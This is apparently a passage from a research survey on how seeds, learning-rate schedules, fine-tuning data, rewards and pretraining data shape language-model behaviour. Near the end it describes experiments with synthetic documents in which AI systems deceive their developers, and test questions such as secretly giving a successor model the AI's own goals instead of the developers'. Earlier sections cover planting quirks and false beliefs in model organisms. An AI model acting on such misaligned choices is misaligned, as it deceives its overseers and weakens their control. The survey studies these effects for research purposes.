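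A single run is therefore better evidence about an average over many prompts than about the answer to one prompt. For example, a different seed might change text-davinci-002's preference for the number 97, even if both runs gave an equally narrow range of answers.

Agreement between runs can also fall as the models improve. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in next-token probabilities. Runs became more alike up to step 256, as their predictions approached word frequencies, and then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed well on common words and function words such as "the", and much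 less on rare words, nouns and verbs.

Fehlauer and colleagues also studied BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words. Runs with different seeds again diverged and then slowly converged, which suggests that this part of the pattern isn't specific to next-token prediction. The BERT runs have no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so the early phases are missing.

Models' predictions usually differ less between seeds than between model sizes. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured these differences in bits per byte of text. Finished 410M runs with different seeds were about 0.1 apart, compared with 0.15 to 1.7 for Pythia models of different sizes. The 0.1 figure excludes seeds 3 and 4 because their training loss spiked.

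Van der Wal and colleagues had identified the same two runs as the only outliers among the 50, with final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one test. Statistics of their weights became unusual long before their scores fell, but these weren't a practical early warning because predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Someone who had trained only seed 3 and compared it with a model made from a different recipe could easily have attributed the difference to the recipe. Both outliers were also of the largest size tested, so larger models may not be as stable as the smaller ones.

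#### Initial weights or data order?

At 160M, PolyPythias also has runs that change only the initial weights or only the data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used models from this set in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to it. They fine-tuned a "teacher" model to favor an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers and checked whether it came to favor the same animal. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded every control student's, and the typical rise in that preference in those cases, in percentage points.

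| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

For these Pythia models, sharing initial weights mattered more than sharing a data order, though some transfer occurred without either. In a set of OLMo models that differed in corpus rather than data order, students passed every control 37 percent of the time when they shared only initial weights with the teacher, and 48 percent when they shared only the corpus. So which random choice matters more depends on the set of models.

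Tang and colleagues also tested checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Some were better teachers but worse students than others, so the two abilities develop separately. Testing only the finished model would not have shown this.

### Timing is not cause

In Fehlauer and colleagues' results, runs began to grow more alike again at around step 2,000. At about the same time, the models became better at using earlier context, a sign that induction heads were forming. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that what followed it will come next. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilize training, but the timing alone does not show that the two changes are related.

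But the learning rate warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak, also ends at around step 2,000. This could affect both the induction heads and the similarity between runs, and Fehlauer and colleagues list it as a possible source of artifacts. More seeds won't settle the question, because every run has the same warm-up. Van der Wal and colleagues note a related problem in their own data, where early changes happen at such similar times in every run that it is hard to tell which ones depend on each other. They suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training, for example by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether the runs still become more alike.

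### An unfinished run is not a shorter run

It is tempting to treat the checkpoint at 150 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token run as a model trained on 150 billion tokens. The learning rate makes them different. Pythia and many other models use a cosine schedule, which in its simplest form is

$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

where $\eta(t)$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\eta_{\max}$ is its peak and $T$ is the planned length of the run. Halfway through, the rate is still half its peak. In a run planned to end there, it would already have fallen to zero. As *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out, the planned endpoint affects every step, so the two models differ even though they have trained on the same amount of text.

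The final drop in the learning rate usually improves a model, so a checkpoint taken before it tends to perform worse than the final model of a shorter run that ended there. Qi, Nie and colleagues (*EvoLM*, 2025) therefore trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters and let the learning rate decay fully in each.

Other methods take less compute. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown, over at most a fifth of the steps, can match a cosine schedule's final loss. One long run can then produce finished models at several training lengths, each with its own cooldown. *WSM* (2025) skips the cooldown and averages the weights of four recent checkpoints, which gave a good estimate of how the model would score after a cooldown.

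Unfinished models can still be compared with each other at the same point in training. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the loss by a nearly constant 2.45 percent and left the best training settings almost unchanged. But those models don't predict the next token, and a behavior such as sycophancy may respond less uniformly than the loss.

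The learning rate often drops at the same time as the training data changes, as in Olmo 3's midtraining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently the 1B OLMo 2 model used the same internal components across examples of a task. On a multiple-choice task about colors, this consistency stayed at or below 15 percent for most of pretraining, then rose to between 30 and 33 percent during the last stage of base training. On a task about identifying the right person in a sentence, it fell from at least 19 percent to 7 percent during that stage. The learning rate was falling while the model trained on selected data, so either could be the cause. Repeating the last stage with the same falling learning rate but ordinary pretraining text would show how much of the change comes from the data.

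## What happens when fine-tuning data or methods are swapped?

Released checkpoints cover only the training runs that a developer chose to do. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that outside researchers can do some of the runs the developer didn't. They can train one base model on another model's fine-tuning data, or keep the data and change the method or the reward.

### The two-by-two design

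The simplest version combines two base models, A and B, with two fine-tuning datasets, 1 and 2. Let $Y_{A1}$ be how often a behavior occurs in base model A after training on dataset 1, and so on for the other three combinations. Three quantities then describe the results:

$$\text{base effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{B1} - Y_{A1}) + (Y_{B2} - Y_{A2})\big]$$

$$\text{data effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{A2} - Y_{A1}) + (Y_{B2} - Y_{B1})\big]$$

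$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{B2} - Y_{B1}) - (Y_{A2} - Y_{A1})$$

The first two are main effects, the average results of changing one factor. The interaction is how much more the switch to dataset 2 raises the behavior in B than in A. If it is zero, the two effects simply add up. In this invented example it is large:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 10% | 12% |
| Base model B | 14% | 60% |

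The base effect is 26 points, the data effect 24 and the interaction 44. The behavior becomes common only when both the base model and the data change. Starting from A and dataset 1, changing only the data adds 2 points and changing only the base model adds 4, far less than the roughly 25 points each that the main effects alone would suggest. Developers who use B should therefore drop dataset 2, but those who use A can keep it. A researcher who tested only A would think the data harmless, and one who tested only B would blame them for nearly all of the behavior.

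### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out where language models get human-like cognitive biases. They fine-tuned the first OLMo 7B and Google's T5-11B, each on its own dataset and on the other's. OLMo's dataset is Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant. T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They trained each combination with three seeds, which produced 12 models.

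They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to paired prompts. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what share of some resources to allocate, and the other prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic shift and a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction expected of people.

Itzhak and colleagues then treated each model's scores as a point in space and checked whether the points grouped better by base model or by dataset. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which for one model is

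$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ its average distance to the models in the other group. An average near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Using 32 bias scores | Using 6,000 scores for single scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
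| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By an algorithm that ignores both labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The clearest case is belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. On logically valid arguments, both base models showed little of it before fine-tuning (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). Afterward, OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10. The bias grew after fine-tuning, but its direction depended on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that fine-tuning data adjust them only slightly.

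#### How strong is the case for pretraining?

The base model matters more than the fine-tuning data in these results, but the groups are barely separate. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, a difference of 12 percent. The difference between models with the same fine-tuning data and models with different data was 4 percent.

The published averages also allow a direct calculation of the main effects. The base effect is larger than the data effect for 18 of the 32 biases and smaller for 13, with one tie. Three biases show how much the pattern varies:

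| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect varies with the base model, while loss aversion varies with the fine-tuning data. For the halo effect, in which one good trait colors the whole judgment, fine-tuning on Tulu-2 gives a higher score than Flan in OLMo but a lower one in T5. Over all 32 biases, the base model accounts for about 45 percent of the squared differences between the four averages, the data for 30 percent and the interaction for 26 percent. Random variation between seeds alone would produce nearly half of that total. After subtracting it, the shares are roughly 55, 27 and 19 percent, so the base model has the largest influence, but the data and the interaction together still account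 for almost half.

The random seed strongly affects some biases. OLMo's three runs on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias, although they all scored 45 or 46 percent on MMLU, the knowledge test. With only one run per combination of model and dataset, a researcher could easily have attributed that difference to the data.

The fine-tuning method may also have made the base model's influence look larger. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. The resulting models recovered at least 85 percent of the MMLU gain from the original fine-tuning, but they reproduced the biases less well. Across biases, the average scores of the new runs correlated at 0.49 with the original fine-tuned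 OLMo and 0.59 with the original fine-tuned T5. That T5 model scored 0.86 on status quo bias and 0.50 on belief bias, while the T5 reruns on Flan averaged 0.19 and 0.10. Longer and fuller training on the same data can evidently have a larger effect than this experiment could detect.

T5 and OLMo also differ in many ways that the label "pretraining" groups together. T5 is larger, learned from other text, has a separate network for reading the prompt, and was pretrained mainly to fill in missing passages. The fine-tuning settings differed too. T5 trained for about 16,000 steps with answers limited to 128 tokens, while OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps with a limit of 2,048 tokens for prompt and answer combined. T5 therefore probably learned from truncated versions of Tulu-2's longer answers. The effect of the base model could come from the pretraining objective or from any of these other differences.

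Itzhak and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a second comparison, which used six public models made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The models again grouped by base model. Llama 2 and Mistral were both trained to predict the next token, so the objective can't explain the difference between them. This suggests that the difference comes from the pretraining text or another part of the pretraining recipe.

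But one team fine-tuned all three Mistral models and two other teams fine-tuned the three Llama models, so grouping by base model also groups by developer. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the division by base model would be the best one by chance one time in ten.

### Random rewards and mathematics

In reinforcement learning, a researcher can keep the questions the same and change the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained the models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group, and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a test of competition math problems, before this training.

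| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

In a Qwen model, rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models, random and incorrect rewards had little effect or lowered scores. The two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The effect of a reward thus depended heavily on the base model, but many researchers had tested only Qwen. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods that need few or no correct labels and found that they worked on Qwen models but seldom on others.

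#### What did the random rewards strengthen?

Shao and colleagues' first clue was that Qwen2.5-Math 7B writes Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it cannot run the code and has to make up the output. Answers with code were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for answers without it. After training on random rewards, up to 96 percent of answers contained code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, nearly half the gain.

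To test whether the code was a cause, they made models begin every answer by saying they would solve the problem in Python. Qwen2.5-Math 7B's accuracy rose to 64.4 percent without further training, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8 to 15.2. They also tried withholding rewards from answers that contained Python. Qwen2.5-Math then no longer improved with the format reward, but it gained as much as before on MATH-500 with the incorrect reward, so code is only part of the explanation.

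OLMo 2 7B picked up the habit of writing code from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The base model never wrote code for these problems, while the SFT version did so 98 percent of the time. Its code answers were right 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers in words. When Shao and colleagues added the rule against Python to the format reward and the incorrect-answer reward, the SFT version gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

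Coin-flip rewards can strengthen a behavior even though they reward and penalize every kind of answer equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping in their revised abstract. GRPO limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, usually to within about 20 percent of its starting value. Once the probability rises past the upper limit, the algorithm ignores further rewards for that token but still applies penalties, and it does the reverse below the lower limit.

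A token that starts at 2 percent can reach either clipping limit, at 2.4 or 1.6 percent. One that starts at 90 percent can fall below its lower limit of 72 percent but can't reach its upper limit of 108 percent, because probabilities stop at 100. Random rewards therefore tend to push likely tokens up. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, their main runs no longer improved over 650 steps, although runs with other seeds sometimes improved or worsened by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

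#### Had Qwen already seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed instead that Qwen's pretraining data contained the test questions. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math 7B completed the rest of the problem word for word 54.6 percent of the time and gave the right answer 53.6 percent of the time. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a benchmark from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed no problem word for word and answered 2 percent correctly.

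Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards came from leaked questions rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics.

The evidence for a leak is convincing, but the conclusion goes a little too far. Long arithmetic expressions are a different task from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The two explanations are also compatible, because if Qwen is likely to recall a stored answer, clipping could strengthen recall just as it strengthens the use of code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that random and incorrect rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.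 On the 2025 AIME, a contest written after Qwen's training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, far less than on MATH-500.

Some of the gain may also come from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template considerably lowers the base model's accuracy, so training can seem to teach mathematics when the model is only getting used to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a well-prompted base model before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

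*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that OLMo models' failure to improve with random rewards isn't a fixed trait. It trained a series of OLMo 2 checkpoints with correct and random rewards on synthetic school math problems. Early pretraining checkpoints barely improved with either reward. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some midtraining checkpoints reached high accuracy even with random ones. All the checkpoints came from the same developer, so the difference must come from what the model had learned by each stage. A random-reward run is therefore a useful control for any claim about reinforcement learning, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends one.

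### Predicting a change from preference data

Training Olmo 3 to imitate the preferred responses made it worse, while DPO made it better. To check whether DPO's advantage lasts, Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints of the 7B model. The run from the DPO checkpoint stayed ahead overall. The run from the SFT checkpoint nearly caught up on the AIME but remained behind on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat on which reinforcement learning did not improve scores.

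Since DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, researchers can study that contrast and predict what the model will learn. In theory, training on preferences ends at

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward implied by the preferences, and $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate features, such as refusing or using tables, each feature multiplies the probability by its own factor. A feature worth 0.1 makes a response about 2.7 times as likely, relative to an otherwise equal one, when $\beta$ is also 0.1. Features that appear more often in preferred than in rejected responses should therefore become more common.

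Sun and colleagues, who saw safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B rise during SFT and fall during DPO, tried to predict the DPO changes without any training. They represented each value as a direction in the model's activations, then measured how far the difference in activations between the two responses in each DPO pair pointed along that direction. The ranking of values by this score had a correlation of 0.741 with their ranking by actual change.

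They then found that most of the change during DPO was a reduced tendency to refuse requests, and that their method was probably detecting this simpler shift. If refusal drives many of the value scores, predicting them all is closer to one successful prediction than to dozens. A model that refuses less also does not necessarily care less about safety.

#### Goodfire's predictive data debugging

Goodfire's method doesn't need a list of values to start from. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only a few texts. They sorted the DPO pairs into topics and clustered the features. For each topic and feature cluster, they calculated

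$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside topic}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside topic}}$$

where $\bar{u}$ is how much more often the features appear in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Subtracting the average outside the topic removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as preferred responses being longer.

They tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the public fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, and comparing its responses before and after DPO. The predictions explained about 90 percent of the variance in how much the features changed. A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58 percent. Many of those prompt types make up only about 0.1 percent of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures may not hold for other topics.

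One prediction, which proved correct, was that DPO would make the model more willing to answer unsafe requests. Others were stranger. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) describes a cluster of fan-fiction prompts in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, and DPO made Olmo more willing to write such stories. A method that starts from a list of values would be unlikely to find this effect. The two accuracy figures, 0.741 and 90 percent, aren't comparable because they come from different base models and measure different outcomes.

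#### From prediction to cause

A successful prediction doesn't prove that a feature caused the change, since another feature of the same responses could have. Goodfire therefore edited the data and trained again. Part of the increase in harmful answers came from pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on the corrected data improved both safety and general performance. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used the same kind of check on OLMo 2 7B, where harmful answers rose sharply from SFT to DPO, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor. Bhalla and colleagues also ran a test with a known cause. To make the model mention goblins, they rewrote 5 percent of the SFT responses and added DPO pairs for 5 percent of the prompts. The model then mentioned goblins in half its answers to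 one set of prompts.

Other methods predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that a dataset would make a Qwen model choose pandas 23 percent of the time, but the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63 percent. For evaluation awareness in Olmo 3, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses in the DPO pairs did not predict the right direction.

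A model's earlier SFT can also distort these experiments, because the SFT data may already have changed the values that a researcher wants to study under DPO. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) avoids this by fine-tuning each base model on filtered data. The researchers took 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 SFT data, used a language model to remove any that touched on one of 66 values, and trained on about 20,000 of the rest.

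### The same behavior installed by different methods

Two models can show a behavior equally often and still differ internally. This matters for tests of interpretability tools, which often use "model organisms", models that researchers have trained to have a quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) installed three harmless quirks in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

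They trained each quirk into the model using seven methods. Six added training to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that describe the quirk, or DPO pairs, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh worked the quirk into OLMo's original DPO data and repeated the DPO stage. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data so that all versions would show the quirk about equally often, and nearly all came within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's rate.

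The next test was whether four interpretability tools could detect the quirk from the model's activations. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods usually changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The most consistent result was that quirks trained with the seventh method were the hardest or second hardest to detect with the oracle and one other tool. Mixing in unrelated data made no consistent difference. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made detection harder in two, easier in two and had little effect in four.

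Random variation seems an unlikely explanation, because retraining with two other data orders changed the scores very little. But Szablewski and colleagues had the resources to run this check only for the cake quirk, which most of the tools detected poorly. The comparison also changes the text along with the method, since documents, conversations and preference pairs contain different text. The text evidently matters, because when they generated new data for the submarine quirk and kept the method and the quirk's frequency the same, the new versions were harder to detect.

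Training a different base model to imitate the quirky model's answers also made the quirk harder to detect. The oracle's average success fell from 41 to 16 percent, although the imitators showed the quirk about as often as the models they copied. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that tools may partly be detecting the unnatural style of the original training data, which the imitators were not trained on.

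*How to train your model organism* (2026) retested 19 of these models and found that the methods also had different side effects. Some versions had become worse at conversation, while those trained on documents had unusual activations. The logit lens, a tool that reads likely next words from a model's middle layers, worked better on versions that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). An interpretability score may therefore depend on how much the training damaged the model, as well as on how the model stored the quirk.

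The side effects of fine-tuning also depend on whether it is applied to the base model or the finished assistant. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 14B on documents that present invented companies and products as real. One version was made by training the assistant directly, and the other by training the base model and adding the resulting change in weights to the assistant. Both versions almost completely accepted the invented entities, with belief scores of 95 and 98 out of 100. But the directly trained assistant became more credulous than the other version about things the documents never mentioned. It gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, compared with 25 percent for the other version and 1 percent for the original assistant.

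Nutter and colleagues repeated the comparison along the Olmo 3 lineage and found that only training done before post-training avoided most of this damage. Someone who installs a quirk in a finished assistant and then sees other strange behavior could easily blame the quirk for damage caused by training the model after post-training.

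## What happens when only the pretraining data changes?

When two base models respond differently to the same fine-tuning, the cause could be anything in their pretraining, from the data to the objective. Researchers can test the effect of the data by pretraining again on different data while keeping the objective, architecture and optimizer the same. If a behavior then changes, the objective can't be its only cause.

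To change only the pretraining data, researchers either train models from scratch on two corpora that differ only in the text of interest, or restart a released model from one of its checkpoints and change the text it trains on from then on.

### Starting over or restarting

Training from scratch measures the full effect of a body of text, including its effect during the first few billion tokens. It is also the more expensive design, and the two corpora are hard to match. The LLM360 models Amber and Crystal trained on such different text that researchers can't trace a difference between them to any one source. Even deleting documents changes more than one thing, because the developer must either train on less text or replace the deleted documents with other text.

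Restarting from a checkpoint takes less compute and is easier to control. It requires the model's weights, the exact order of the remaining data and the optimizer state, which includes running averages of past updates that affect later ones. Biderman and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in Pythia. They restarted the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models trained on deduplicated data from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, or 7 percent of the run. They then finished training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also did this over the last 63 billion tokens, or 21 percent of the run.

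Biderman and colleagues measured the effect with two tests. WinoBias checks whether a model gives more probability to the pronoun that fits an occupation's stereotype. Every swap lowered this score, and the 6.9B model went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the other one. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Bias also fell at every size on this test, most clearly in the larger models, which started with more. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models' bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

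Both versions of the pronoun swap fall within the deduplicated models' second pass through their corpus, so the models had already trained on the same documents with the original pronouns. The experiment therefore shows the effect that swapping pronouns late in training can have. A model trained from scratch on swapped text might behave differently.

#### A restart with random assignment

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, from October 2026, adds random assignment to the restart design. The researchers reran the 1B OLMo 2 model's midtraining, which covers 50 billion tokens, or a little over 1 percent of base training. They needed only one new run because the Allen Institute had already released one that could serve as the control. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same seed, so they saw the same text in the same order except where the researchers had substituted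 their own documents.

The substitutes came from 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The researchers matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and how well the model could already predict them, then picked one at random to include in training. The inserted text made up 0.135 percent of the stage's tokens.

Let $L_{\text{treated}}(d)$ and $L_{\text{control}}(d)$ be the average log probability per token that the two models give document $d$. The gain for that document is

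$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{control}}(d)$$

and the estimated effect of training on a document is the average difference in gain within the $N$ pairs:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\tau(d_{i,\text{in}}) - \tau(d_{i,\text{out}})\big]$$

For the 4,832 pairs of new documents that went in once, the effect was 0.0221, which makes each token about 2.2 percent more probable. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 because the treated model had trained on other arXiv papers. The effect of training on a particular paper was only 0.0232. A researcher who compared the two models on the inserted papers alone could have overestimated that effect almost threefold.

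The researchers then put both models through the official SFT, DPO and RLVR stages with identical data and seeds, and 89 percent of the average effect remained. But the effect varied so much between individual documents that, even with the control model for comparison, a simple test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Thirteen pairs were enough to detect the average effect 80 percent of the time.

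This study measured how well a model predicts documents, which is simpler than a behavior such as sycophancy. Researchers could use the same design to test a behavior by inserting documents that might cause it and comparing the two models' answers. The arXiv result suggests that they should also test related behaviors that the documents don't mention, to see how far the effect spreads.

### Which habits does reinforcement learning amplify?

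Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning strengthened Qwen's tendency to write Python, but nobody outside the company could check whether that tendency came from the pretraining data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own 150M- and 1B-parameter models on known mixtures of mathematical text.

Most of the mixtures included at least one of three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million problems with Python solutions written by GPT-3.5. OpenMathInstruct1 also has solutions in code, but a different model wrote them. OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in words. Each set has distinctive tags or formatting, so the researchers could tell which set a model's answer resembled. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, and rewarded only correct answers.

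A 150M model pretrained on all three sets answered in a mixture of formats at first. Within one pass over the GSM8K questions, it was answering almost entirely in the style of TinyGSM, and its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. By the end of training, the share of questions it could solve at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

Reinforcement learning usually settled on the format in which the base model was most accurate, but not always. Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. The base model wrote 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, and reinforcement learning moved it to TinyGSM. When they doubled the copies of OpenMathInstruct1 to eight, the new base model used the two formats in about the same proportions as the first, and it was again more accurate in the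 TinyGSM format. But reinforcement learning moved this model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and it ended up less accurate than the first model.

The two base models gave much the same answers, but the same reinforcement learning changed their behavior in opposite directions because their pretraining data differed. This is a problem for studies that compare only a base model with its finished version.

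Model size and the penalty used in reinforcement learning also affected the outcome. During reinforcement learning, a 1B model pretrained on all three sets moved toward answers in words, the format it had used least before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems without code. In the 150M model, a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model's probabilities preserved some answers in words. These results make it more plausible that Qwen's Python habit came from solved problems in its pretraining data, but they don't show that it did.

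### Do documents about AI change how a model behaves?

Language models read a great deal about AI, including science fiction and research on how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will learn to expect an AI assistant to misbehave, and then misbehave when it plays that role. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea with 6.9B models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Their main comparison has four models:

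- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary data.
- The filtered model trained on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. This took out 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, and repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- One model received the ordinary data plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents in which AI systems choose misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers.
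- Another received the ordinary data plus about 1 percent of documents in which AI systems face similar choices and act as their developers intended.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to give it the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. Tice and colleagues averaged each model's answers over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders. On the 2,671 questions that have matching synthetic documents, the base models chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time without data filtering, 31 percent with filtering, 51 percent with the misaligned documents and 9 percent with the aligned ones.

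Tice and colleagues wrote no synthetic documents for the other 1,503 questions. The aligned documents still lowered the rate on these questions from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The misaligned documents left the rate at 40 percent.

A model that guessed at random would score 50 percent, so the 51 percent may reflect guessing more than a preference for misalignment. A tendency to choose the first option also pulls the score toward 50, because the test presents the options in both orders. This tendency was strongest in the unfiltered model, which may account for some of the difference between it and the filtered model. Neither guessing nor this tendency explains the 9 percent, since both move scores toward 50.

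#### What post-training did

All the models then went through identical SFT and DPO, mostly on Olmo 3's public data. Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The post-trained models had no system prompt in these tests.

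| Synthetic documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| None, filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 |

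The model trained with misaligned documents throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 26.9 percent against 34.9 percent. Adding such documents only late in training made the final model worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

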